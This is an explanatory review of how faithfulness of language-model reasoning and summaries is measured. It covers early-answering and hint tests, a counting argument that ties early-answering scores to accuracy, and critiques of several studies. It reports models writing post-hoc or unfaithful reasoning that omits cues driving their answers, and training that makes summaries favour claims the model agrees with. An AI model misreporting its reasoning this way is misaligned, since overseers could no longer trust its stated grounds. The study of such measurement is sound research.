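# Conflicts between faithfulness evaluation and other capability objectives in large models

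## What faithfulness scores measure and how they can conflict with other goals

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two properties of what a large language model writes. Reasoning faithfulness is whether the reasoning a model writes down matches the way it reached its answer. Source faithfulness is whether a summary or an extracted answer contains only what the source contains. Both properties can be scored, and when developers raise one of these scores, something else they want, such as the share of right answers, sometimes gets worse. More capable models also sometimes score lower on faithfulness. It isn't always clear whether the problem is with the model or the score.

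### Chain of thought, accuracy and robustness

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model notes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Breaking a problem into steps like this often raises accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly.

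Early on, people got models to reason this way by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now also train models to do it, largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's attempts at a problem according to the final result and makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), the prevailing version bases the reward on a simple fixed check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code runs. Because such a check doesn't cover the reasoning steps, a model can earn full reward even if its written reasoning had little to do with its answer.

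Robustness means keeping the right answer when someone adds misleading or irrelevant material to the input or to the reasoning. A robust model still answers 30 when the triangle question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". Barez and colleagues point out that a model may instead copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. That model fails on both robustness and reasoning faithfulness, and a test of only one of these properties would miss the other failure.

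### Five properties that are easy to mix up

The usual definition of reasoning faithfulness comes from work on explaining older language systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. By this definition, a chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry that a judge could be given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misreports how the model reached it, and would be better off with no explanation.

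Source faithfulness is the degree to which an output contains only what a given document contains, whether or not the document is true. Factuality is agreement with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a news article about a London mayoral election. One system's summary added that the election was in 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because the article never mentions the year. In the paper's human evaluation of one-sentence news summaries, more than 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was wrong, so an unfaithful summary was nearly always inaccurate too. Models that have absorbed more correct knowledge presumably make more true additions, so the distinction matters more in practice now than it did in 2020.

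Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4, and a chain of thought can get full marks even if it is confused, explores wrong paths or has no bearing on the final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures it less directly, using length, repetition and backtracking, along with a test of whether a weaker model can complete the task from a half-finished chain.

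An invented example shows how the five properties differ. A town leaflet says the local bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1913. A user pastes in the leaflet, asks what year it gives, and adds "I think it's 1931." The model writes "The second paragraph gives 1931" and answers 1931. That answer is faithful to the source but not factual. The reasoning is legible, and it is plausible because nearly anyone would accept it. If the user's remark changes to "I think it's 1940" and the model answers 1940, again citing the second paragraph, then the remark probably determined the first answer too, in which case the original reasoning was not faithful. If the model had instead written "bridges open in odd-numbered years, so 1931", its reasoning would have been legible but not plausible.

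Some definitions of faithfulness include correctness. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is both sound reasoning and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. Wang and colleagues describe a hand-labelling scheme that counts a case as faithful only if the answer and the reasoning are both right. Under definitions like these, a model that gets more answers right will tend to look more faithful, so they are poorly suited to testing whether accuracy and faithfulness conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is more useful here because it allows an explanation to be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

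Honest errors, in which faithful reasoning leads to a wrong answer, appear in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of chains of thought with human labels. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) count 682 chains in the benchmark's released data that are correct and faithful, 107 correct and unfaithful, 281 wrong and faithful, and 233 wrong and unfaithful. Correctness and faithfulness are distinct but related, since about 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful reach wrong answers. Some of that link may come from the labelling, because the annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was right when they judged the reasoning.

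### Why reasoning faithfulness has only proxies

Anyone can check source faithfulness by opening the source, but checking reasoning faithfulness would require comparing the text with a computation spread over billions of numbers. Nobody can yet read that computation as a reasoning process, as Emmons and colleagues note. Human judges can't solve this problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was faithful, they wouldn't need the explanation, and that human judgement actually measures plausibility. This objection applies equally to the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench.

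Researchers therefore score things that ought to go along with faithfulness:

- They alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short (the early-answering test) or corrupting a step (the inserted-mistake test), and check whether the answer changes. How far it changes is the model's reliance on its reasoning.
- They plant a cue in the prompt and, where the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue (the hint test).
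- They compare the conclusion stated in the reasoning with the final answer, which gives reasoning-answer consistency.
- For source faithfulness, they check whether the document supports each claim in the output, often with a second model that estimates whether one text follows from another.

These proxies often disagree. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that in some models, more than half of the chains that fail the hint test by omitting the planted cue count as faithful under other measures. They explain that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a chain that omits the cue may just be incomplete. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score well on one proxy at a time. Among four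 tests that alter the reasoning, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a science dataset and 51 of 72 on a logic dataset. These rates are better than chance but far lower than we would expect if all four tests measured the same thing.

Ground truth about faithfulness is available in a few artificial settings. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used them to label 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models. Most existing scores did little better than guessing. The best had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear whether these results carry over to ordinary questions, but they leave little reason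 to accept any single score without other evidence.

### Three kinds of conflict

When a faithfulness score falls as something else rises, the cause may be the score itself, the training or the task. Each cause needs a different remedy and can be identified by different observations.

A **built-in dependence** is a conflict that the formula of a score produces. The score moves with capability even if the model's honesty about its reasoning stays the same. The step-removal score in FaithCoT-Bench shows how. For a chain of $T$ steps ending in answer $a$, it is

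$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\bigr|$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to $a$. The intention is that a high value means the answer really hangs on the stated steps. But a model that has properly solved a problem can often work out a missing step again, so its probability barely moves and it gets a low score. Angdembay and colleagues found just this pattern. Correct answers with reasoning that humans had labelled faithful averaged 0.230, and correct answers with reasoning labelled as an after-the-fact justification averaged 0.405. Used as intended, the score ranked chains worse than a coin flip would (AUROC 0.349, on 633 chains from two smallish open models). The human labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, so this isn't proof that the score measures the opposite of faithfulness. It does fit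 the suspicion that the score partly measures how little help the model needed.

A conflict that shrinks when the score is corrected is a sign of a dependence built into the score's formula. One correction is to subtract what the model could have answered without any reasoning. Another is to compare models only on questions that none of them can answer without reasoning. The formula caused the gap if it closes after the correction, but if most of it remains, either the gap has another cause or the correction was a bad one.

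A **training trade-off** occurs when optimising a model for one property lowers another. Running the same test on one model at each stage of its training gives better evidence of this than comparing finished models from different companies, which differ in size, data and much else. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for source faithfulness in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asking models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model agrees with and the other made the opposite claim. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of faithful summaries differed between the two versions by 6.3 percentage points after training on example answers, and by 26.1 points after the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model summarised the documents it agreed with almost perfectly, so it had not simply become bad at summarising.

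That control is important because training also tends to raise capability. A score that inherently depends on capability will then drift from stage to stage and look exactly like a training trade-off. Distinguishing this drift from a real trade-off requires a corrected score or a comparison condition like the agreeable documents.

**Conflicting requirements** arise when two goals require different outputs for the same input. In the bridge leaflet example, source faithfulness requires 1931 and factuality requires 1913. Neither a more capable model nor a better score can remove this conflict. Writing down the ideal output under each goal and comparing them shows whether a conflict exists. Deciding which goal applies resolves it, but it returns when an evaluator applies the other goal without saying so.

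In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied tests that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual one. On 900 answers that humans had labelled for factual correctness, most automatic judges came closer to the human labels when their instructions were switched from the faithfulness rule to the factual one. A correct answer with no extra detail passes both rules, so the rules conflict only when users also want the detail, which they usually do.

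Evaluators often plot such conflicts as a trade-off frontier, the set of models or settings where nobody can raise one property without lowering the other. Suppose one setting of a model gets 80% of answers right with a faithfulness score of 0.6, and another gets 85% right with a score of 0.5. Neither is better on both measures, so both can be on the frontier. A setting with 78% and 0.5 can't be, because switching to the 80% setting improves both accuracy and faithfulness. A drop in one property is therefore evidence of a real trade-off only if the model was already on the frontier. The frontier also includes only the models and settings people have tried, and its shape depends on the score they chose. If that score depends by construction on the other property, the dependence will bend the curve even if no real trade-off exists.

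### Are larger or more accurate models more faithful?

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to June 2025, found contradictory results on whether larger models are more faithful. An early study reported that faithfulness rises with model size up to around 13 billion parameters, then falls. A follow-up across several model families saw a similar curve and found that more accurate models tended to be less faithful, which another group's results supported. Two other groups concluded that larger models are generally more faithful. Studies also disagree about the length of reasoning. One group suggested that penalising long reasoning may make it less faithful, while another found that unfaithful reasoning is usually longer.

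The survey attributes the contradictions to differences in evaluation methods and models. To explain the finding that accuracy and faithfulness diverge, it also suggests that stronger models can often reach the right answer despite an incomplete or mistaken chain of thought. If so, tests that damage the reasoning and check whether the answer changes will score those models as less faithful because they are good at the task.

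Later work tested more models but did not find a simpler pattern. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran hint tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7% to 89.9% of cue-driven answers, and model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate of faithful reasoning varied by 12.9 percentage points. A falling score in larger models could mean that they misreport their reasoning more or that they need it less, and an uncorrected plot of score against size would not distinguish the two.

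## Early-answering tests and models that already know the answer

The early study that found faithfulness peaking at around 13 billion parameters used the early-answering test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or remove it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning apparently didn't affect it. But a model that can answer a question correctly without reasoning will usually give the same answer with it, because both answers are right. It therefore gets a low faithfulness score, even if everything it writes about its reasoning is true.

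### How the test works

The test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning that a model writes when its answer is already fixed. The order of the text doesn't reveal this, since a model can write its reasoning first and still have had the answer from the start. The test has four steps:

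1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question and then picks an answer.
2. The researchers split the chain into sentences and make shortened copies. The first copy is empty, the second has one sentence, the third has two, and so on.
3. They put each copy in place of the original chain and ask the model for its answer again.
4. They record how often the answer after each cut matches the answer after the full chain.

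To turn this into one number, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning the model saw, and took the area over the curve (AOC). Suppose that for four-sentence chains the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% with one sentence, 60% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.675, so the AOC is 0.325. If the answers never changed, the AOC would be 0. They calculated the AOC separately for each chain length, then averaged the results, giving more weight to more common lengths.

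They ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter model and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight datasets. Most chains had three to six sentences.

| Questions | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
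| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues found that the AOC had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC although reasoning added only one point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag reasoning made the model less accurate. They took this as a sign that reasoning can be faithful without being useful. But ranking the tasks from lowest to highest accuracy without reasoning gives almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest AOC, with only TruthfulQA out of place. Lanham and colleagues suggested a reason for this, that a model may rely on its reasoning more when it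 can't do the task without it.

### The 2023 scaling result

Running every cut on every model would have taken a lot of compute, so Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes using only the most drastic cut, which removes all the reasoning. They scored each model by the share of questions on which this changed its answer. They justified the shortcut by noting that it ranked the tasks in the same order as the full AOC.

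The models, all from one company's family, ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight tasks, and more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven. Lanham and colleagues then tested sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models changed their answers less on every kind of sum, and models of every size changed their answers less on the easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task, and that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning is important.

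The specific sizes are now of historical interest, since the largest of these models solved fewer than half of the algebra problems even with reasoning, but the shape of the curve still needs explaining. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so they apparently couldn't use it, while the largest models needed it less. On four of the eight tasks, the model with the highest faithfulness score also gained the most accuracy from reasoning. We would expect these results if the score measured how much a model needs its reasoning rather than whether that reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer.

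### How accuracy limits the score

We can derive the dependence on accuracy by counting questions. Let $p$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with reasoning, $q$ the share it answers correctly without it, and $b$ the share it answers correctly both ways. Each question has one correct answer.

- On the share $b$, the answer can't have changed, because both answers are the right one.
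- On the questions it gets right one way only, which make up $p + q - 2b$ of the total, the answer must have changed.
- On the rest, which it gets wrong both ways, the answer may have changed from one wrong option to another.

The share of changed answers, $c$, is therefore at least $p + q - 2b$ and at most $1 - b$. Nobody needs to know $b$ to make use of this. It can't be larger than the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and putting that value into the first expression gives a minimum of $|p - q|$. It also can't be smaller than $p + q - 1$, since the two sets of right answers have to fit into one set of questions, and putting that into the second expression gives a maximum of $2 - p - q$. So whenever $p + q$ is at least 1,

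$$|p - q| \;\le\; c \;\le\; 2 - p - q.$$

A model that gets 95% of answers right with reasoning and 40% without it must have an early-answering score between 0.55 and 0.65. A model that gets 95% right either way must score between 0 and 0.10. The first model would therefore score higher even if it misdescribed how it reached every answer and the second described its reasoning perfectly.

Both ranges in this example are 0.10 wide because the width is always twice the error rate in whichever condition the model does better. As accuracy in that condition rises, the range narrows and the score can reflect less besides accuracy. When a model makes no errors with reasoning, both limits equal $1 - q$, so the score equals its error rate without reasoning.

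This dependence is built in, and it also affects the full AOC, because the same limits apply at each cut, with $q$ replaced by the accuracy after that cut.

One possible correction is to use only questions that the model can't answer without reasoning. If the test removes all the reasoning, this reverses the problem, and more accurate models would look more faithful. On those questions $q$ is 0, so every right answer is a changed answer, and the score is at least $p$. Removing only part of the reasoning is more useful, since it can still show whether the model's answer was already fixed halfway through.

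For weak models, the limits barely constrain the share of changed answers. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.25, as expected from guessing among four options, the share can be anything from 0 to 1. What determines the share within this range mattered when other researchers tried to reproduce the scaling result.

### Three more model families and a correction

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). They used the same eight sets of questions and reported the share of answers that did not change, which they called unfaithfulness.

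The general pattern partly held up, but the peak at 13 billion parameters did not. Among Pythia DPO models, the 1-billion-parameter model was the most "faithful". Llama 2 models became steadily less faithful as they got larger, which suggests that any peak was below 7 billion. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend on their own.

Their figures for Llama 2 on ARC Easy can be compared with the limits derived above:

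| Llama 2 model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75.4% | 72.8% | 24.1% | 2.7% to 51.8% |
| 13 billion | 83.5% | 83.1% | 17.1% | 0.4% to 33.4% |
| 70 billion | 92.4% | 91.8% | 8.1% | 0.6% to 15.9% |

The score falls by two thirds from the smallest model to the largest, but at every size it is about half of the maximum possible given the model's accuracy. The fall in that maximum accounts for nearly all of the drop, which can therefore be explained without assuming that the largest model's reasoning was less honest.

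The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on all 500 ARC Easy questions. It got 22.8% of them right, so it can't have known the answers in advance, and was instead picking the same letter each time. On TruthfulQA, where the right option in the original data is always A, the same model scored 100% without reasoning.

Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit by measuring how often a model sticks to a letter when someone shuffles the options. Write $a_0(x)$ for the letter a model picks on question $x$ without reasoning, $a_1(x)$ for the letter it picks with reasoning, and $\tilde{x}$ for the same question with its options shuffled. Over $n$ questions,

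$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[a_0(x) = a_1(x)], \qquad N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[a_0(x) = a_0(\tilde{x})], \qquad U_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U}{N},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $U$ is the original unfaithfulness score and $N$ is the letter habit. After the correction, the very small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the V-shape for Pythia DPO became much shallower.

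After the correction, more accurate models looked less faithful. Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score across models and tasks ($R^2 = 0.740$), compared with almost none in the uncorrected score ($R^2 = 0.025$).

Some of that increase comes from the correction itself. $N$ is close to 1 for a model that nearly always picks the same letter, but close to 0.25 for a model that reliably picks the right answer, because shuffling four options leaves that answer under the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by $N$ can therefore make the second model's unfaithfulness up to four times as large as the first's, even when both have the same $U$. Bentham and colleagues also used a simpler measure that involves no division. They shuffled the options differently in the two conditions and counted how often the model chose the same option, whatever its letter. The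 link with accuracy was even stronger on this measure ($R^2 = 0.862$).

A correlation can't by itself show that a score is invalid. More accurate models might do more post-hoc reasoning, in which case a valid score would follow accuracy too. Bentham and colleagues dispute this as a general rule, since it would mean that capable models, whose written reasoning often looks plausible, reason differently from people whenever they solve a task well. They advise against using the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness. The $R^2$ supports a narrower claim, that the corrected score added little information beyond accuracy among these models. Even that depends on the models they chose, many of which did no better than guessing on some tasks. The counting argument is stronger evidence against the test, because it holds for any model, whether or not its reasoning is faithful. Both results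 remove one reason to think that accurate models' reasoning is unfaithful, but neither shows that it is faithful.

### A large jump that is probably an error

The test is still in use on much stronger models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (January 2026), Mehta applied it to four models then at or near the frontier, using 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Mehta tested whether self-consistency, which means sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer, affects faithfulness as well as accuracy. Mehta sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem, separately prompted the models for only the final number, and counted a chain as faithful if its answer differed from that number.

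| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness more than tripled with five chains, while its accuracy fell slightly. Mehta attributes this to overthinking, in which the model second-guesses correct initial answers, and calls it a clear trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy.

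This is hard to believe. The model writes each chain from the same prompt without access to the others, so sampling more chains doesn't give it more chances to reconsider its answer. The score is an average over individual chains, so going from one chain to five should make it more precise but shouldn't systematically raise or lower it. Chance doesn't explain the jump either, because with 100 problems a score of 0.27 has a standard error of only about 0.04.

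The accuracy limits strengthen this suspicion because they nearly contradict each other. The prompt that asks for only the number is identical in all three runs, so accuracy without reasoning should be about the same in each. With one chain, an accuracy of 0.78 and a score of 0.270 mean that accuracy without reasoning must be at least 0.51. With five chains, an accuracy of 0.743 and a score of 0.891 mean that it must be at most 0.37. The 0.743 is the accuracy of the majority vote, which can differ from the accuracy of the average chain, but this doesn't do much to reconcile the figures. The average chain would have to be right no more than 60% of the time when the model writes five, compared with 78% when it writes one.

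Other details also suggest a problem in the data processing:

- An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, so some problems must be missing from that figure.
- The paper reports about 10,400 calls to the models, which is exactly the number needed for the chains of thought. That leaves none for the answers without reasoning.
- The 95% confidence interval for the one-chain score of 0.270 runs from 0.23 to 0.31. A hundred yes-or-no results would give an interval about twice as wide.

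One likely cause of the jump is the rule that any mismatch counts as faithful. If the software failed to find the number in a reply, or picked out the wrong one, the two answers would differ and the chain would score 1. The prompt without reasoning allowed only 50 tokens (roughly 35 to 40 words), so a model that started to show its working could have been cut off, and the software could have taken a number from the middle of the calculation. Such errors in the answers without reasoning would raise the faithfulness score without changing accuracy, which is roughly what happened. The paper doesn't report how many replies the software failed to read, so this explanation is a guess, but either way the jump isn't good evidence about Claude Opus 4.5.

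With 98% accuracy and a score of 0.440, DeepSeek must have got between 54% and 58% of the problems right without reasoning. Its "faithfulness" score is almost exactly its error rate when it has to answer immediately. By 20 chains the score had risen to 0.541, which would put accuracy without reasoning below 48%, although nothing about that prompt had changed. So even the smaller changes in the table may be noise in the answers without reasoning.

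### Changing what a model knows

Models differ in many ways besides what they know, so a cleaner approach than comparing them is to keep the model and the question the same and change only how much the model is likely to know. Resck, Sun and colleagues did this in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026) by changing the language. They gave 1,347 professionally translated multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The eight languages were English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and the amount of web text available in them differs by a factor of nearly 100 million.

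Four of the eight subjects, such as clinical medicine and world religions, mostly require knowledge, while the rest, such as formal logic and algebra, mostly require working something out. Resck and colleagues predicted that models would rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. Reliance should therefore rise in languages with less training text, but mainly on the knowledge questions, because a maths problem needs working out in any language.

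One test replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite, and compared the effect in English and Yoruba on questions that a model had answered in both languages. On knowledge questions, the answer changed only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. The probability of the answer changed at all for 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba.

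But the early-answering test was the exception. Resck and colleagues kept the first third of each chain and measured how far the probability of the original answer dropped. On knowledge questions, the drop was not clearly larger in languages with less text, and on reasoning questions it was smaller. Differences in chain length didn't explain this. Another test replaced the whole chain with dots, which is closer to what Lanham and colleagues did in their size comparison. The probability of the original answer did drop more on knowledge questions in languages with less text, but the number of answers that changed hardly varied between languages. The support for the hypothesis therefore comes mostly from tests that corrupt the reasoning and from shifts in probability, not from the count of changed answers, which the 2023 scaling result was based on.

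That contradicts the counting argument less than it may seem to, because the score has to be low only when a model is highly accurate. In this study, accuracy fell from 67% in English to 31% in Yoruba, where guessing would give 25%. At 31% accuracy, almost any share of changed answers is possible.

The Yoruba results also rest on a small and possibly unusual set of answers. The models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and two of the four models contributed very few of the usable Yoruba answers. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the rise in reliance on the chain for knowledge questions was half as steep and no longer statistically significant, although the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions remained.

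Within any one language, the answers a model was less sure of didn't depend more on its reasoning. If a lack of knowledge drives reliance on reasoning, it should do so between questions as well as between languages. Resck and colleagues reply that the cause may operate at the level of the whole language. They may also have measured confidence too late, after the model had read its own reasoning. By then it is nearly always close to certain, so its confidence may be a poor guide to what it could have recalled beforehand.

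### A score for the kind of dependence

All the scores so far measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) measures the kind of dependence, namely whether a model uses the steps its text presents as grounds for the answer or something else in the text.

A strong language model first reads the chain and marks, for each step and for the final answer, the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies it. Liu and colleagues call this set the semantic support. They then compare the probabilities that the tested model assigns in three situations, when it sees everything written so far, when it sees only the question and the support, and when it sees only the question. From these they calculate two quantities:

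$$D_1 = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{everything}} \,\|\, P_{\text{support}}\bigr), \qquad D_2 = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{support}} \,\|\, P_{\text{question}}\bigr), \qquad \text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. $D_2$ measures how far the supporting steps shift the model's probabilities, and $D_1$ measures how much further the rest of the text shifts them. The score for a whole response sums each quantity over all the steps and the answer before taking the ratio.

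A right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm and an area of 30 square centimetres. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter and writes two steps, "The third side is 13 cm" and "The area is 30 square centimetres", before answering 30. Only the first step supports the answer. Suppose also that the model gives 30 a probability of 0.2 from the question alone, 0.6 with the first step added, and 0.9 with both steps. If all other answers are treated as a single alternative, $D_2$ is 0.38 and $D_1$ is 0.23, so the unfaithfulness of the answer is 0.37. More than a third of the dependence comes from a step that is irrelevant to the perimeter, probably because the model is copying the 30.

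This score doesn't penalize a model for already knowing the answer. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, an early-answering test would show almost no reliance on the reasoning, but $D_1$ and the unfaithfulness are both 0. However, the score is unstable when it is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Changing the last probability to 0.99 raises the unfaithfulness from 0 to 0.62. Summing over many steps should help, but the score for the answer alone needs care when the model is confident from the start.

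Liu and colleagues checked the score by giving a model its own earlier answer, telling it that an expert agreed, and instructing it not to mention this. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose slightly on all three datasets, as expected. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, it rose from 0.031 to 0.050.

They then compared the unfaithfulness scores of right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of 0 means no relationship. For the same Qwen3 model, the values for the final answer were −0.124 and −0.121 on the two maths datasets and 0.253 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. For whole responses, the values were 0.188, 0.147 and −0.181, in the same order. The links are weak and change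 sign between datasets, and Liu and colleagues report no consistent pattern for their other models either.

One component of the score, $D_2$, was however higher at the final answer for this model's wrong answers than for its right ones on all three datasets, with values of 0.525, 0.254 and 0.417. The supporting steps had a larger effect on the model when it answered wrongly, perhaps because those questions were harder. $D_2$ is the component most like the early-answering test, since it compares the answer with and without the relevant reasoning. Correctness was linked to the amount of dependence but mostly not to the share, although the link was weaker in the other models.

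This result doesn't contradict that of Bentham and colleagues, who compared models and tasks with different accuracies, whereas Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from one model. It shows that a score based on altering a model's input need not track whether its answers are correct.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to reduce their unfaithfulness. On MATH, a 4-billion-parameter model had an unfaithfulness score of 0.173 before any fine-tuning, 0.198 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.183 with their best method. The method therefore recovered only part of the faithfulness lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 78.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain in faithfulness is too small to show whether a large one would reduce accuracy.

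### What low reliance tells a reader

The early-answering test can reasonably be defended. A low score may be a poor measure of honesty, but it is still a fact about the model that is useful to anyone who reads its reasoning. If the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning doesn't mean the answer depends on that mistake. Finding no mistake isn't very reassuring either, since the model might have written equally convincing reasoning for a wrong answer.

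In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it wrote the first word of its reasoning, and used this activity to predict the model's final answer. The prediction had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was weakest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where reasoning improved accuracy the most overall. The models seem to have settled on an answer early when they could do the task without reasoning, and later when the task required it.

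Being able to predict a model's answer doesn't prove that the model had committed to it, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This changed the answer more often than equally strong pushes in random directions. When the push produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often supported it. In one case, the new answer followed from the model's false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A model that starts with a false belief could plausibly do the same without any interference, and its reasoning would look coherent to a reader.

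Low reliance deserves attention and will probably become more common as models get better at answering without reasoning, but it is a mistake to treat it as a sign that the reasoning is false. Lanham and colleagues warned in their original paper that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest this might happen because a capable model has absorbed the content of the steps into its parameters and uses it even when not asked to write the steps out. The written steps could then accurately describe what the model had already done. The early-answering test can't distinguish this from a made-up justification, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

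It would be clearer to call the result a reliance score and to report accuracy with and without reasoning next to it. Readers could then see how much of the score those two figures determine. If a new model scores lower than an old one only because it gets more answers right without reasoning, its written reasoning has become less useful for predicting or correcting what it does. That makes oversight harder, but it doesn't mean the new model misreports its reasoning more often.

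A model that relies little on its reasoning can also still be influenced by what the reasoning says. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But on questions asking whether a statement contains an anachronism, where the models hardly needed to reason, a chain that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers.

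## Planted hints, inserted mistakes and models that resist them

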